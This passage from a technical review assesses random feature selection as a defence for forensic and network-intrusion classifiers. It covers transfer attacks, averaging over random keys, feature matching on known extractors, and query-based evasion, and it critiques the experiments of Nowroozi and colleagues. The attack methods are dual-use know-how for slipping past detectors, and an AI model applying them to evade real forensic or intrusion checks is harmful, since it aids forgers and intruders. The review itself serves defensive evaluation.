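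The larger obstacle is a target with a different kind of architecture, usually a transformer. The four-surrogate attack just described succeeded about 78% of the time against two convolutional networks, but 30% and 34% against two transformers. *NAT* (2025), which trains a generator to disrupt individual neurons in the source, averaged 84.0% success over 16 architectures and 25.0% over seven transformers.

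Researchers are narrowing the gap in transfer between convolutional networks and transformers. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability Via Feature Permutation Attacks* (Wu and Luo, 2025) rearranges values within some of a convolutional network's feature maps during the attack, so that distant parts of the image influence one another as they do in a transformer. This raised attack success by up to 14.57 percentage points on transformers and up to 7.68 on convolutional networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports better transfer in both directions when the surrogate was trained on adversarial examples.

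*RobustBlack* (2024) reports that even the most advanced black-box attacks still struggle against fairly simple forms of adversarial training. But adversarial training changes the feature extractor as well as the classifier. Randomly selecting features from the flatten layer, or training an SVM on them, leaves the extractor unchanged, so these defences provide none of the difference between model families that makes transfer difficult.

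### The missing test on random features

No published study appears to have tested an attack with a verified margin against heads trained on random subsets of a network's features. Li and colleagues proposed testing defences based on randomisation next, including the 2019 defence. Chen and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2018, but with hand-designed features, in which they varied how far the attack went past the decision boundary.

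The closest test for learned features is in *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022), which ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on network-traffic classifiers with its confidence set to 0 and to 100. Raising the confidence from 0 to 100 changed the average accuracy of the random-feature SVMs by less than 1.5 percentage points at every subset size, which seems to favour the defence.

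It probably isn't, because the attacks hardly differed. Raising the confidence from 0 to 100 lowered the PSNR by only 1.0 dB on one source network and 1.4 dB on the other. When Li and colleagues enforced a margin of 100 on the shallow network for median filtering, the same attack's PSNR fell by almost 27 dB. The data and networks differ, but the most likely explanation is a fault Li and colleagues had already described: the software accepts a confidence setting but returns an example that doesn't reach it. The abstract of a successor study, *A random deep feature selection approach to mitigate transferable adversarial attacks* (Nowroozi, Mohammadreza and colleagues, 2025), lists the same eight attacks and mentions no margin.

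The missing experiment would take fairly little work. It would use the 2019 detectors, with heads trained on all n features and on about 30, and attack the same manipulated patches at a series of margins on the original network. The experimenters would have to check that each attack had reached its margin, save the attacked patches with whole-number pixel values, and record both the average and the spread over the 50 draws. They should also measure how many of the same patches each head detects before the attack. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing with at least one surrogate whose internal features closely resemble the target's and one whose features don't. The original network is an obvious choice for the first, and a separately trained VGG-16 would do for the second.

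If minimal attacks explain why retraining alone stopped so many attacks in 2019, accuracy for the heads with all n features should fall towards zero as the margin grows. The heads with 30 features are harder to predict because, in the Gaussian model of 2018, strengthening the attack helps against independent features but makes little difference against correlated ones of similar variance, and Barni and colleagues never measured which case their learned features resemble. If accuracy for these heads levelled off well above zero at large margins, that would be the first good evidence that random selection itself protects a network.

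Even then, aiming for a margin on the old head might not be the strongest attack available to someone who doesn't know which features were drawn. *RaPA* (2026) shows that existing transfer attacks rely heavily on a tiny subset of the source network's parameters. A small random selection of features could easily leave out the ones such an attack depends on, which may be part of why the defence worked in 2019. RaPA switches off random parameters of the source during the attack, which is close to attacking many random subsets at once. This spreads the perturbation's effect more evenly and improves transfer.

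## Attackers who know the design or can query the system

An adaptive attacker who knows everything about the defence except which features were drawn can go further than RaPA by training heads on their own random feature subsets and looking for one perturbation that fools most of them.

### Averaging over possible keys

The usual way to find such a perturbation is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues published in 2018 as an attack on defences that transform the input at random. The attacker follows the gradient of the average over many random outcomes instead of the gradient for a single one. For random feature selection, the random outcome is the set of selected features. Let S₁ to S_N be N draws, with a head h_i trained on each, and let a positive score mean "manipulated". The attacker then lowers the average score

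$$\bar{h}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\big(S_i\,\varphi(x)\big), \qquad \nabla \bar{h}(x) = J_\varphi(x)^T\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^T\, \nabla h_i\big(S_i\,\varphi(x)\big),$$

where J_φ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. When φ is a neural network, the attacker can add up the gradients of all the heads first and send the sum back through the extractor once. Most of the computation is in the extractor, so attacking a hundred small heads takes little more time than attacking one.

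In the earlier two-feature example, lowering both features evaded all the detectors at once, but the smallest attack on the full detector raised one of the features. An attacker can find the better direction by averaging the best single-feature detectors. Their scores are v₁ and 0.5v₂, so the average is proportional to 2v₁ + v₂, and an attack on it lowers both features.

Chen and colleagues tried this on their SPAM-feature detectors, assuming that the attacker knows k. They trained 50 or 100 SVMs on different random subsets of the features and attacked the average. The attack worked better with 100 SVMs than with 50, and was about as effective as attacking the full detector. Against the median-filter detector, it was always somewhat worse. They read these results as confirmation that the defence holds against more elaborate attacks.

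The result is weaker than that, because the attack's success was still rising at N = 100, the largest value tested. With k = 20 and n = 686, 50 draws leave about 23% of the features out of every subset, so the attack ignores them. This falls to about 5% with 100 draws and 0.3% with 200. A larger N might have helped the attacker further, and an attacker could easily train a few hundred SVMs.

They also ran the test only on unnormalised features. Averaging helps the attacker find a better direction, so it should help most with normalised features, where the ordinary attack's direction was nearly useless. On the other hand, they let the attacker edit the feature vector directly, which is easier than changing pixels. Their pixel attack on a single detector already took about two hours per image.

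The result also depends on what the attacker averages. Chen and colleagues describe the attack in terms of the SVMs' raw scores, and one very negative score can outweigh several that are still positive. Suppose the attacker instead averages the probability of "manipulated" that each head assigns, and continues until the average is 0.1. At most one head in five can then still detect the manipulation, because each head that does assigns a probability of at least 0.5.

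Chen and colleagues mention two other attacks that they did not try. An attacker could target a single random subset of k features, or the k most important features according to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. No published study appears to have tried any of these attacks on features learned by a network, although Barni and colleagues proposed the averaging attack in 2019.

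### Why a huge number of keys does not settle the matter

There are about 4 × 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 30 features from the 1,728 of BayarNet2016, but an attacker can estimate how well a perturbation works across them by testing it on a random sample. If they train heads on 100 random selections of 30 features and the perturbation fools 70 of them, it will fool between about 60% and 80% of all possible heads, with 95% confidence. As in an opinion poll, the margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. The attacker can run this test on their own computer and then decide whether the likely success rate is high enough.

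An earlier defence relied on its large number of random outcomes and failed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it with zeros at random positions to 331 pixels, giving 12,528 possible patterns. They considered an attack on all of these patterns "computationally impossible" and tested weaker ones. When the attacker did not know about the randomisation, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of one undefended network to 0%, but the same network with random resizing and padding still classified 96.9% of the attacked images correctly. A single large gradient-sign step, which depends less on details of the source network, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 52.4%.

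Combined with adversarial training, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues overcame it a year later by applying the same random transformations during the attack, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recount in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Li and colleagues later used this diverse-inputs method against forensic networks. The method draws one random pattern per step, so it does not have to try all 12,528.

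Random feature selection could still be stronger than random resizing, because two subsets of 30 features may have nothing in common, while two resized copies of a picture contain nearly the same information. One perturbation may not be able to fool heads that rely on different features.

### When the attacker has the feature extractor

An attacker who has the extractor φ can ignore both the key and the head. Suppose they alter a manipulated image until its full feature vector equals that of some genuine photograph t, so that φ(x′) = φ(t). Then

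$$h'\big(S\,\varphi(x')\big) = h'\big(S\,\varphi(t)\big)$$

for every selection S and every head h′, whether it is an SVM or a neural network. If the detector accepts the genuine photograph, it must accept the altered image too.

An exact match is rarely possible with a small change to the pixels, but an approximate one can be enough. Let L be the most that the head's score can change per unit of distance between its inputs. Then

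$$\big|h'(S\varphi(x')) - h'(S\varphi(t))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert S(\varphi(x') - \varphi(t))\rVert \;\le\; L\,\lVert \varphi(x') - \varphi(t)\rVert.$$

If the genuine photograph's score is m away from the decision threshold, the classifier accepts the altered image whenever its features are closer than m/L to those of the photograph. For a linear SVM, L is the length of the weight vector, and m/L is the photograph's distance from the boundary. For a Gaussian SVM, L is at most √(2γ/e) times the sum of the weights α_i. This limit is usually loose, so an attack can succeed well outside it.

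Selecting k of the n features at random shrinks the remaining mismatch to about √(k/n) of its size, or 13% for 30 features out of 1,728. This doesn't necessarily help the attacker, because the distances between genuine and manipulated images shrink too. But the bound shows that a defender can't rely on randomness once the match is close. The defender would need heads that react sharply to small differences, which tend to make mistakes on ordinary images.

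Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) gave the best early evidence that close matches are possible, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took pairs of unrelated photographs and, without using class labels, changed the first by at most 10 grey levels per pixel to bring its features at a late layer as close as possible to those of the second. The network then gave the first photograph the class of the second in 95 of 100 pairs, and on several other networks the rate was 97% to 100%. In 71% of cases for the main network, the altered photograph also had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space as the second.

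Sabour and colleagues also found that the features of the altered pictures resembled those of natural images. A head that rejects strange feature vectors would therefore have difficulty detecting this attack, which fits what Biggio and Roli saw when they made large changes to the iCub images. Matching worked better at late layers than at early ones, and a defence that replaces only the last few layers leaves the late layers before them available to the attacker.

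### New heads on known extractors

Sabour and colleagues kept each network's own head, but Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested heads that the attacker had never seen. They studied transfer learning, where a developer makes a "student" network by copying most of a public "teacher" network and training new final layers for a different task. The attacker has the teacher but not the student's weights or training data. For each of 1,000 pairs of images, the team altered one image so that the teacher's features for it approached those of the other. They limited the change with a measure of visible structural difference, and set the limits low enough that they could not see the change.

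A targeted attack succeeded if the student assigned the altered image to the class of the image it imitated. An untargeted attack succeeded if the student assigned the altered image to any wrong class, and the attacker could choose the easiest of five images to imitate.

| Student's task | Layers copied unchanged | Accuracy without attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
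| Faces | 15 of 16 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.2% | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 95.6% | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The untargeted result for irises is weak evidence, because that student model misclassified images after almost any disturbance. In the rest of the table, the attack weakens as more of the student network is retrained.

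Wang and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of running the Carlini-Wagner attack on the teacher's own head and passing the results to the students. Fewer than 0.3% of these images fooled any student, but matching the features fooled the same face recogniser every time. Testing only the attack on the teacher's head would therefore have made a system with a new head look almost immune. All the 2019 tests of random deep features used attacks on the original head. The comparison isn't exact, because the students had different tasks from their teachers, while the 2019 heads kept the original task. Even so, Wang and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to treat the 2019 tests as a measure of security.

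*Headless Horseman* (2020) measured how much less effective an attack is when it ignores the head. The attack replaces the head with the average feature vector of each class, and pushes an image's features away from the average for its own class and towards the others. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 grey levels, it reduced a separately trained network's accuracy to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for PGD using the source network's head. At smaller strengths, the results of the two attacks differed by at most about three percentage points.

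The attack did less well in a second experiment, where the attacker knew only which public extractor the target used and nothing about its classes or data. The attack raised the target's error from 22% to 66%, but random noise of the same size raised it to 44%, half that increase. *Headless Horseman* also cites earlier work by Prabhu and Whaley that had not managed a successful attack in the two-class case. Most forensic detectors have two classes, so the other results may not apply to them.

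Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, attacked models without imitating a genuine image. They created inputs that drive one feature to an extremely high value and keep the others at or below zero, and relied on the new head giving that feature a large weight for some class. Against a face recogniser with five people, 87.8% of the inputs produced a confident identification on the first try. The inputs can start from a blank image, so they need not look like a face. The attack is therefore a way to get past an automatic check rather than a human examiner.

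Random feature selection should work well against this attack, because a head that uses 30 of 1,728 features would leave out the one inflated feature more than 98% of the time. Rezaei and Liu also found that a head that models the distribution of normal feature vectors rejected every crafted input, though it misidentified 7.4% of strangers' faces as known people. Neither defence would work as well against feature matching, which changes many features at once and keeps them within their normal range.

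By 2025 and 2026, researchers were treating an attacker who has the extractor but not the head as a standard case, because so many applications build on the same few public models. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) damages a vision model's final features and its attention mechanism together, without using labels, so that one perturbation works against every application of the model. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) pursues the harder goal of making the unseen application give the exact answer the attacker chose. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that such attacks survive when the application's developer retrains the extractor, and tries to make the extractor more robust.

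None of these studies trained heads on secret subsets of the features. The equality above also holds for such heads, so the open question is how closely a forger can match features in a forensic task without visibly damaging the image. Forgers have an advantage over the attackers in these studies because they usually still have the picture from before the manipulation. It shows the same scene and has the features of a genuine photograph, so they could use it as the image to imitate.

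### When the attacker can send queries

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot query the detector. That is reasonable for a forensic laboratory that examines a few images in private, but not for a service that checks uploads and returns a verdict. Once the defender has fixed the key, the detector always gives the same answer for the same image, so an attacker who can query it can study it like any other classifier.

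The attacker doesn't have to learn the key, because attacking the decision itself is easier. Identifying which 30 of 1,728 features were drawn takes about 215 bits, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so recovering the key requires at least 215 answers and probably many more. If the detector returns a score, the attacker can instead add small random changes to the image and keep only those that lower the score. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker can search for the direction in which the smallest change to the image changes the verdict.

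Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024) report results for both approaches on undefended networks in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The Square attack, which tries random square patches and needs scores, reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.6% with 1,000 queries per image. An attack that used only the final decisions reduced it to 0.0%. Older methods were much less efficient, and one needed about a million queries in a comparison by Rezaei and Liu.

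The attacker can also use the system's answers to train a surrogate and then attack the surrogate, as Papernot and colleagues did to Amazon's deployed classifier with 800 queries. That classifier only had to recognise digits, and imitating a forensic detector would probably take more queries. But an attacker who also has the extractor only needs to imitate the head, which is a much smaller task in a network such as BarniNet2018.

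Hiding features in an ensemble does not prevent this either. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) probed a majority vote among classifiers that each used a separate subset of the features. The attacker could combine what the probes revealed about each subset to produce inputs that closely resembled legitimate ones.

Queries can also reveal which extractor a defender uses. For each candidate, Wang and colleagues made images that set all of its features to zero. When the candidate was the true teacher, the student's output depended only on constants in its last layer, and its class scores were unusually even. Ten images per candidate were enough to identify all seven teachers they tried and to distinguish two versions of the same teacher. With random feature selection, the features would still be zero, because any subset of zeros contains only zeros.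 The test requires that the student have several classes and that the attacker can see its scores.

### Fresh randomness on each query

A defender can make probing harder by adding randomness each time the system runs. Nguyen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the features near the end of the network at each query. An attacker who compares the scores of two slightly different images then can't be sure whether the scores differ because of the images or the noise.

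Suppose the attacker tries random changes with variance μ per pixel and the defender adds noise with variance ν per feature. To a first approximation, the chance that the attacker misjudges whether a change helped is

$$P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{2\nu\,\lVert\nabla_{\varphi}\mathcal{L}\rVert^2}{\mu\,\lVert\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}\rVert^2}}.$$

Here 𝓛 is the quantity the attacker tries to lower, and the two gradients measure how sensitive it is to the features and to the pixels. P is zero without noise and approaches one half as the noise grows. At one half, the attacker learns nothing from a comparison.

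An attacker can weaken this defence by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M. The table shows the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 classifier under the Square attack. The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point.

| Noise on features | Answers averaged per step | Total queries | Accuracy under attack |
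|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Yes | 1 | 1,000 | 61.0% |
| Yes | 1 | 10,000 | 58.4% |
| Yes | 10 | 1,000 | 46.7% |
| Yes | 10 | 10,000 | 23.1% |

Ten times as many queries hardly helped an attacker who relied on single answers. Averaging answers helped even when it left the attacker with only a tenth as many steps, and it was most effective when the attacker had enough queries to average without reducing the number of steps.

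This kind of noise also cannot replace a secret key. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output, and they point out that, under this assumption, an adversarial example for the original also works on the noisy version. Their defence therefore addresses attackers who search by querying, and should do little against someone who builds the attack on a copy of the original network. They leave transferred attacks to future work.

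Fresh randomness also lets an attacker resubmit an image until the classifier gets it wrong, which Lucas and colleagues call the "Nag Factor". If a randomised classifier gets an attacked image right with probability p on each try, the chance that it is right N times in a row is p^N. At p = 0.9, it gets all ten of ten tries right only 35% of the time. A classifier with fixed randomness gives the same answer on every try, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a defence that votes over many noisy copies of an image. In every setting they tried, the defence was less robust against repeated attempts when it used fresh noise than when it always used the same noise.

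They then asked whether randomness helps against an attacker who knows the whole network. Two of three well-known defences were about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise. The third uses an image generator to clean up the input, and its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% when the noise was always the same. Alternating between three noise patterns restored it to 88%. Most of the protection in all three came from processing that does not have to be random.

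By this argument, the 2018 and 2019 designs are better in one respect, because the defender draws the features once and keeps them. If the defender instead trained many heads and picked one at random for each query, an attacked image that fools 40% of the heads would get through within five tries 92% of the time. With a fixed key, submitting the same image again gives the same result, so an attacker whose image fails has to come up with a different one.

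### Rate limits, private extractors and new keys

The simplest defence against probing is to limit the number of queries. The limit may have to be very low to stop attackers from imitating the classifier, because 100 labelled files were enough to train a useful surrogate in the 2013 PDF study. A service can also compare each query with earlier ones and block users who submit many near-copies. Neither measure affects an attacker who already has the extractor, because feature matching needs only one submission.

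Keeping the extractor private removes that shortcut, so the attacker must again transfer an attack between separately trained networks. This is harder, but far from impossible with attacks that aim for a confidence margin. In experiments by Sabour and colleagues, other networks misclassified on average 54% of the images that matched features on one network, usually not as the class that the attacker had aimed for.

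A defender who started from a public network (the teacher) can retrain their copy (the student), but light retraining may change too little. Wang and colleagues retrained every layer of one student according to a popular tutorial, and the targeted attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when only the last layer was new. They then retrained students while requiring their features to move away from the teacher's. For faces, targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.6% to 95.7%. Untargeted success only fell from 100% to 91.5%. It is unclear which figure is the better guide for a two-class forensic detector, where targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Retraining took about two hours instead of a few minutes, and the defender loses the main convenience of random feature selection, which is being able to leave the feature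 extractor unchanged.

Changing the key takes much less computation, because the defender only has to train a new head. It makes a surrogate of the old head less accurate and sets back anyone trying to work out which features were selected. But an image that failed under the old key may succeed under the new one, so frequent changes bring back the problem of repeated tries. An attacker who keeps the answers collected under several keys can also train a surrogate on all of them. That surrogate will approximate the average over keys, which is the target that expectation over transformation needs.

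## 2022 to 2025: the defence applied to network-traffic classifiers

In September 2022, Nowroozi and colleagues applied random feature selection to a detector that labels network connections as harmless or malicious. An intruder can open thousands of connections and needs only some of them to get past the detector, whereas an image forger may get only one chance. The detector keeps the feature extractor of a convolutional network and replaces the head with an SVM on k randomly drawn features from the flatten layer, to "decrease the attacker's knowledge" of the target. Barni and colleagues had tried the same design on image-forensics detectors in 2019, along with retrained neural heads, which Nowroozi and colleagues left out.

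### How well attacks transfer between traffic classifiers

The defence is useful only if attacks on traffic classifiers transfer. Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) with two convolutional networks, one with nine convolutional layers and one with fifteen. They used three datasets. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, before and after infection with botnet software. DGA contains domain names of popular websites and names that malware generates automatically. RIPE Atlas consists of network measurements.

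When the source and target had learned from different datasets, no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time. This is weak evidence about transfer, because changing the dataset also changed the task. For example, a network trained to recognise malicious domain names has not learned to classify pictures made from an infected camera's traffic. In the 2018 image-forensics study, by contrast, both datasets contained photographs and the task stayed the same.

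The more useful tests kept the dataset the same and changed the architecture. On N-BaIoT and DGA, five of 30 attacks transferred, with success rates between 63% and 100%. A sixth reached 50.2%, just over the team's threshold of 50%, but they don't count it as transferring. Most of the others were close to zero. As in image forensics, transfer depended on which network the attack was made for. On the DGA domain names, I-FGSM at its two weaker settings always transferred from the fifteen-layer network to the nine-layer one and never in reverse. The results for RIPE Atlas may not be separate measurements, because their distortion figures repeat those of the other two datasets almost exactly.

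Some attacks failed to transfer even though they changed the input heavily. On N-BaIoT, I-FGSM changed pixels by more than 20 grey levels on average but fooled the other architecture at most 2% of the time. As with other attacks from standard software, the altered inputs were probably still close to the source network's decision boundary.

Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*, therefore modified the attack software to continue past the decision boundary, up to a distortion limit. They attacked a nine-layer and a three-layer network, both trained on UNSW traffic data. The modified attacks transferred 41% to 80% of the time from the deeper network to the shallower one, and 80% to 100% of the time in reverse, usually with more distortion. The algorithm as printed checks the target network's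 output while it runs, which an attacker without access to the target can't do. The team didn't run the unmodified attacks on the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the success came from continuing past the boundary.

Even switching to a very different kind of target model stops only some attacks. In 2021 Nowroozi and colleagues replaced a convolutional target with a long short-term memory network, which reads its input as a sequence. One attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 23.6%, and another's fell from 63% to 0.1%. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested language models as targets, using boosted decision trees, a small neural network and logistic regression as surrogates. On UNSW-NB15, the dataset that Nowroozi and colleagues used for their defence, these attacks fooled the language model 29% to 40% of the time.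 An SVM that uses the attacked network's own features is much more similar to that network than the targets in these two studies are to their source models.

### From traffic records to pictures

The UNSW-NB15 dataset comes from a traffic generator that mixes realistic everyday activity with synthetic attacks. It has about 2.5 million records, each with 48 features. Nowroozi and colleagues dropped six features, including the addresses and port numbers, and arranged the remaining 42 values in a 6 by 7 grid. That is too small for a convolutional network, so they enlarged each grid to a 64 by 64 pixel image. This gave them 319,480 images each of harmless and malicious traffic.

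The two networks are the shallow and deep designs from the 2019 study, again with n = 1,728 and n = 3,200. They reached test accuracies of 95.9% and 96.4%, even though neighbouring values in these grids were only adjacent in a table, not related as neighbouring pixels in a photograph are.

The team then followed the 2019 procedure. For each k of 5, 10, 30, 50, 200 and 400, they drew k features 50 times and trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel on every draw, using 60,000 pictures per class. They also appear to have trained one SVM per network on all n features. Training one SVM took about 15 minutes at k = 30 and more than two and a half hours at k = 400, so a defender with a small k could change the key often.

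Using fewer features barely reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic. With five features, the SVMs averaged 95.1% for the shallow network and 93.8% for the deep one, and with 30 or more, all averages were about 96%. Each picture is made from only 42 numbers, so the thousands of features that a network computes from them must overlap heavily, which makes the small loss less surprising.

The team took 500 malicious records per network and applied eight attack methods from standard software, running the Carlini-Wagner attack at two confidence settings. Two of the eight, I-FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), are the same algorithm with different settings. Most attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The main exception was DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary and fooled the shallow network only 38% of the time. Nowroozi and colleagues describe these rates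 as evidence of transfer, but they appear to have measured them on the source networks.

### Whether anyone could send the attacked traffic

The attacks in the 2022 paper changed the picture's pixels directly. An intruder can change them only by changing the traffic, because the detector's own software computes the 42 values from the packets and draws the picture from those values.

Each of the 42 values fills roughly 98 pixels, which must change together for the picture to still correspond to a record, but pixel attacks don't enforce this. If the enlargement is a simple linear stretching, a random change to the 4,096 pixels has about 1% of its squared size in the 42 directions that a change in the record could produce. An adversarial perturbation isn't random and may have a larger share in those directions, but most of it probably has no counterpart in any record.

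A valid record also has to describe possible traffic. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) points out that altered traffic must obey the internet's basic protocols, and that a record with a negative port number would be recognisably fake. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), which also uses UNSW-NB15, treats some fields as fixed and others as open to change. An attacker can usually lengthen a connection without making the traffic invalid. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) emphasises that other features depend on each other, so the attacker has to change them consistently. For instance, the average packet size has to equal the number of bytes divided by the number of packets.

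Even attacks with such limits built in can produce impossible traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) kept packet counts as whole numbers, all values non-negative and the protocol fixed, but says that an attacker might still not be able to produce the resulting records. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) reports that in an experiment by Alhussien and colleagues, 25% of the samples from a constrained Carlini-Wagner attack failed to mimic valid traffic.

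Researchers disagree about how useful it is to test attacks without the constraints of real traffic. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), a practical attack must act on real traffic, keep both the connection and the malicious function working, and need little or no knowledge of the detector. Few published attacks meet these conditions, but Adv-Bot does. It builds botnet traffic using independently trained surrogates and never contacts the target. Transfer is therefore a realistic threat here, even if most of the experiments are unrealistic. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) changes traffic features without protocol limits and treats the results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that anyone could send such traffic. The 2022 results should be read the same way.

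*A Novel Perturb-ability Score* defends testing detectors with attacks on features, arguing that a detector that withstands these will also withstand practical attacks. That would follow if the detector withstood every possible change to the features, but Nowroozi and colleagues measured only how often examples generated by a few attack algorithms fooled their SVMs.

An attack restricted to real traffic might transfer better than one that can change pixels freely. Free pixel changes produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, and there is no particular reason for SVMs trained on different features to classify those the same way. An intruder who pads and delays packets until a connection resembles ordinary browsing produces a record that every SVM has been trained to classify as harmless. But this intruder has far fewer changes to choose from. No published test appears to show which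 effect is larger for random features.

### Matched and mismatched features

The team ran the attacked pictures through the extractor and tested the SVMs in two ways. In the matched test, each SVM received the features it had trained on. In the mismatched test, each SVM received 50 different random feature selections of the same size, and the team averaged the results over all 2,500 pairings.

Nowroozi and colleagues distinguish these tests by how much the attacker knows. In the mismatched test, the attacker has "limited knowledge" and knows k, but not the classifier or the positions of the drawn features. In the matched test, the attacker has "semi knowledge" and also knows those positions, but not the classifier or its parameters.

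These descriptions don't fit the tests. A deployed detector always extracts its own features, so an attacker's ignorance of the key can't make the detector use the wrong ones. The mismatched test would be realistic only if an attacker could feed numbers straight into the SVM, or if the defender's software had lost the key.

An SVM that receives the wrong features would probably misclassify ordinary traffic too, but the paper does not report its accuracy there. All the attacked records are malicious, so an SVM that labels records malicious three times out of four, more or less at random, scores 75%. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* includes harmless traffic in its evaluation to measure false alarms.

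In the matched test, which is the realistic one, the SVMs are about 96% accurate on equal numbers of harmless and malicious records, so they classify at least about 92% of each kind correctly. A general bias towards labelling records malicious therefore can't explain much of their accuracy under attack.

But the matched test doesn't show what happens when the key leaks, because the attacker doesn't use it. Both tests use the same attacked pictures, which the team built on the original network with its original head. An attacker who had the positions of the k selected features could train an SVM on those features and attack that. The matched test therefore repeats the 2019 situation, in which the attacker doesn't know that the head has changed.

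The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy under attack over the nine sets of attacked pictures. All figures are percentages.

| k | Shallow, matched | Shallow, mismatched | Deep, matched | Deep, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45–78 | 45–51 | 16–80 | 12–27 |
| 10 | 53–59 | 51–59 | 23–86 | 19–37 |
| 30 | 64–74 | 61–76 | 41–80 | 33–44 |
| 50 | 57–72 | 64–75 | 39–73 | 37–48 |
| 200 | 60–64 | 58–60 | 62–71 | 67–76 |
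| 400 | 69–71 | 69–72 | 33–58 | 45–56 |
| n | 0–0.6 | 0 | 0–0.6 | 0–0.6 |

The figures Nowroozi and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that the SVMs are more robust in the mismatched test. With fewer than n features, the score is higher in the matched test than in the mismatched test in 62 of 108 comparisons, including all 36 for the deep network with k at 50 or less. At k = 5, the deep network scores 12% to 27% in the mismatched test, which describes no real detector, and 16% to 80% in the matched test.

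They call a detector secure if it classifies more than 60% of attacked records correctly. Such a detector could still misclassify almost 40% of them, while the same SVMs misclassify about 4% of records without an attack.

Few settings meet even this standard. In the matched test, all nine scores exceed 60% only at k = 30 and k = 400 for the shallow network, and only at k = 200 for the deep one, so no value of k works for both. The team reports that 200 features are also enough for the shallow network, but its score against DeepFool at that setting is 59.8%. They also picked the best k after seeing the results on the attacked records, whereas a defender has to choose k before the attack.

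### How much depends on the attack

The figures for individual attacks are more informative than the averages. The next table gives the deep network's results at k = 10 in the matched test, with attacks ordered by distortion. It omits the single-step FGSM for a reason explained below.

| Attack | PSNR | Success on the source network | Accuracy of the SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 37.5 dB | 100% | 23.0% |
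| BIM | 43.8 dB | 99% | 33.1% |
| PGD | 44.5 dB | 98% | 34.8% |
| JSMA | 54.2 dB | 96% | 84.0% |
| DeepFool | 59.2 dB | 58% | 56.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 100 | 60.0 dB | 100% | 85.5% |
| L-BFGS | 61.0 dB | 100% | 48.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 61.3 dB | 96% | 85.0% |

The three attacks with the most distortion were the most effective. The Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence 0 changed pixels by only about 0.2 grey levels (root mean square), and the SVMs caught 85% of the results. I-FGSM changed them by about 3.4 grey levels, which is still modest, and got 77% past the SVMs. L-BFGS was an exception, far more effective than its tiny distortion would suggest. DeepFool's row also overstates the defence's success, because 42% of its attempts hadn't fooled the source network either. Still, much of the apparent security against the lower-distortion attacks seems to come from how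 little they changed the pixels. The pattern also holds at k = 5 but fades at larger k, and at k = 200 all the scores lie between 62% and 71%.

The omitted FGSM results are almost certainly a mix-up. Across the four sets of tests, the FGSM and I-FGSM scores agree to within 0.04 percentage points in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the two exceptions look like misprints of a single digit. But on the shallow network, FGSM changed the pixels by an average of 80 grey levels and I-FGSM by 3. Attacks that different shouldn't produce nearly identical scores, so the team probably ran the same files twice.

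### The zero with all features

With all n features, the SVMs classified almost none of the attacked records correctly. Taken at face value, this means that replacing the neural head with an SVM gave no protection, and that all the protection shown in the table above came from selecting features at random. This is nearly the opposite of the 2019 result, where a new head alone stopped about half of the attacks and accounted for most of the protection.

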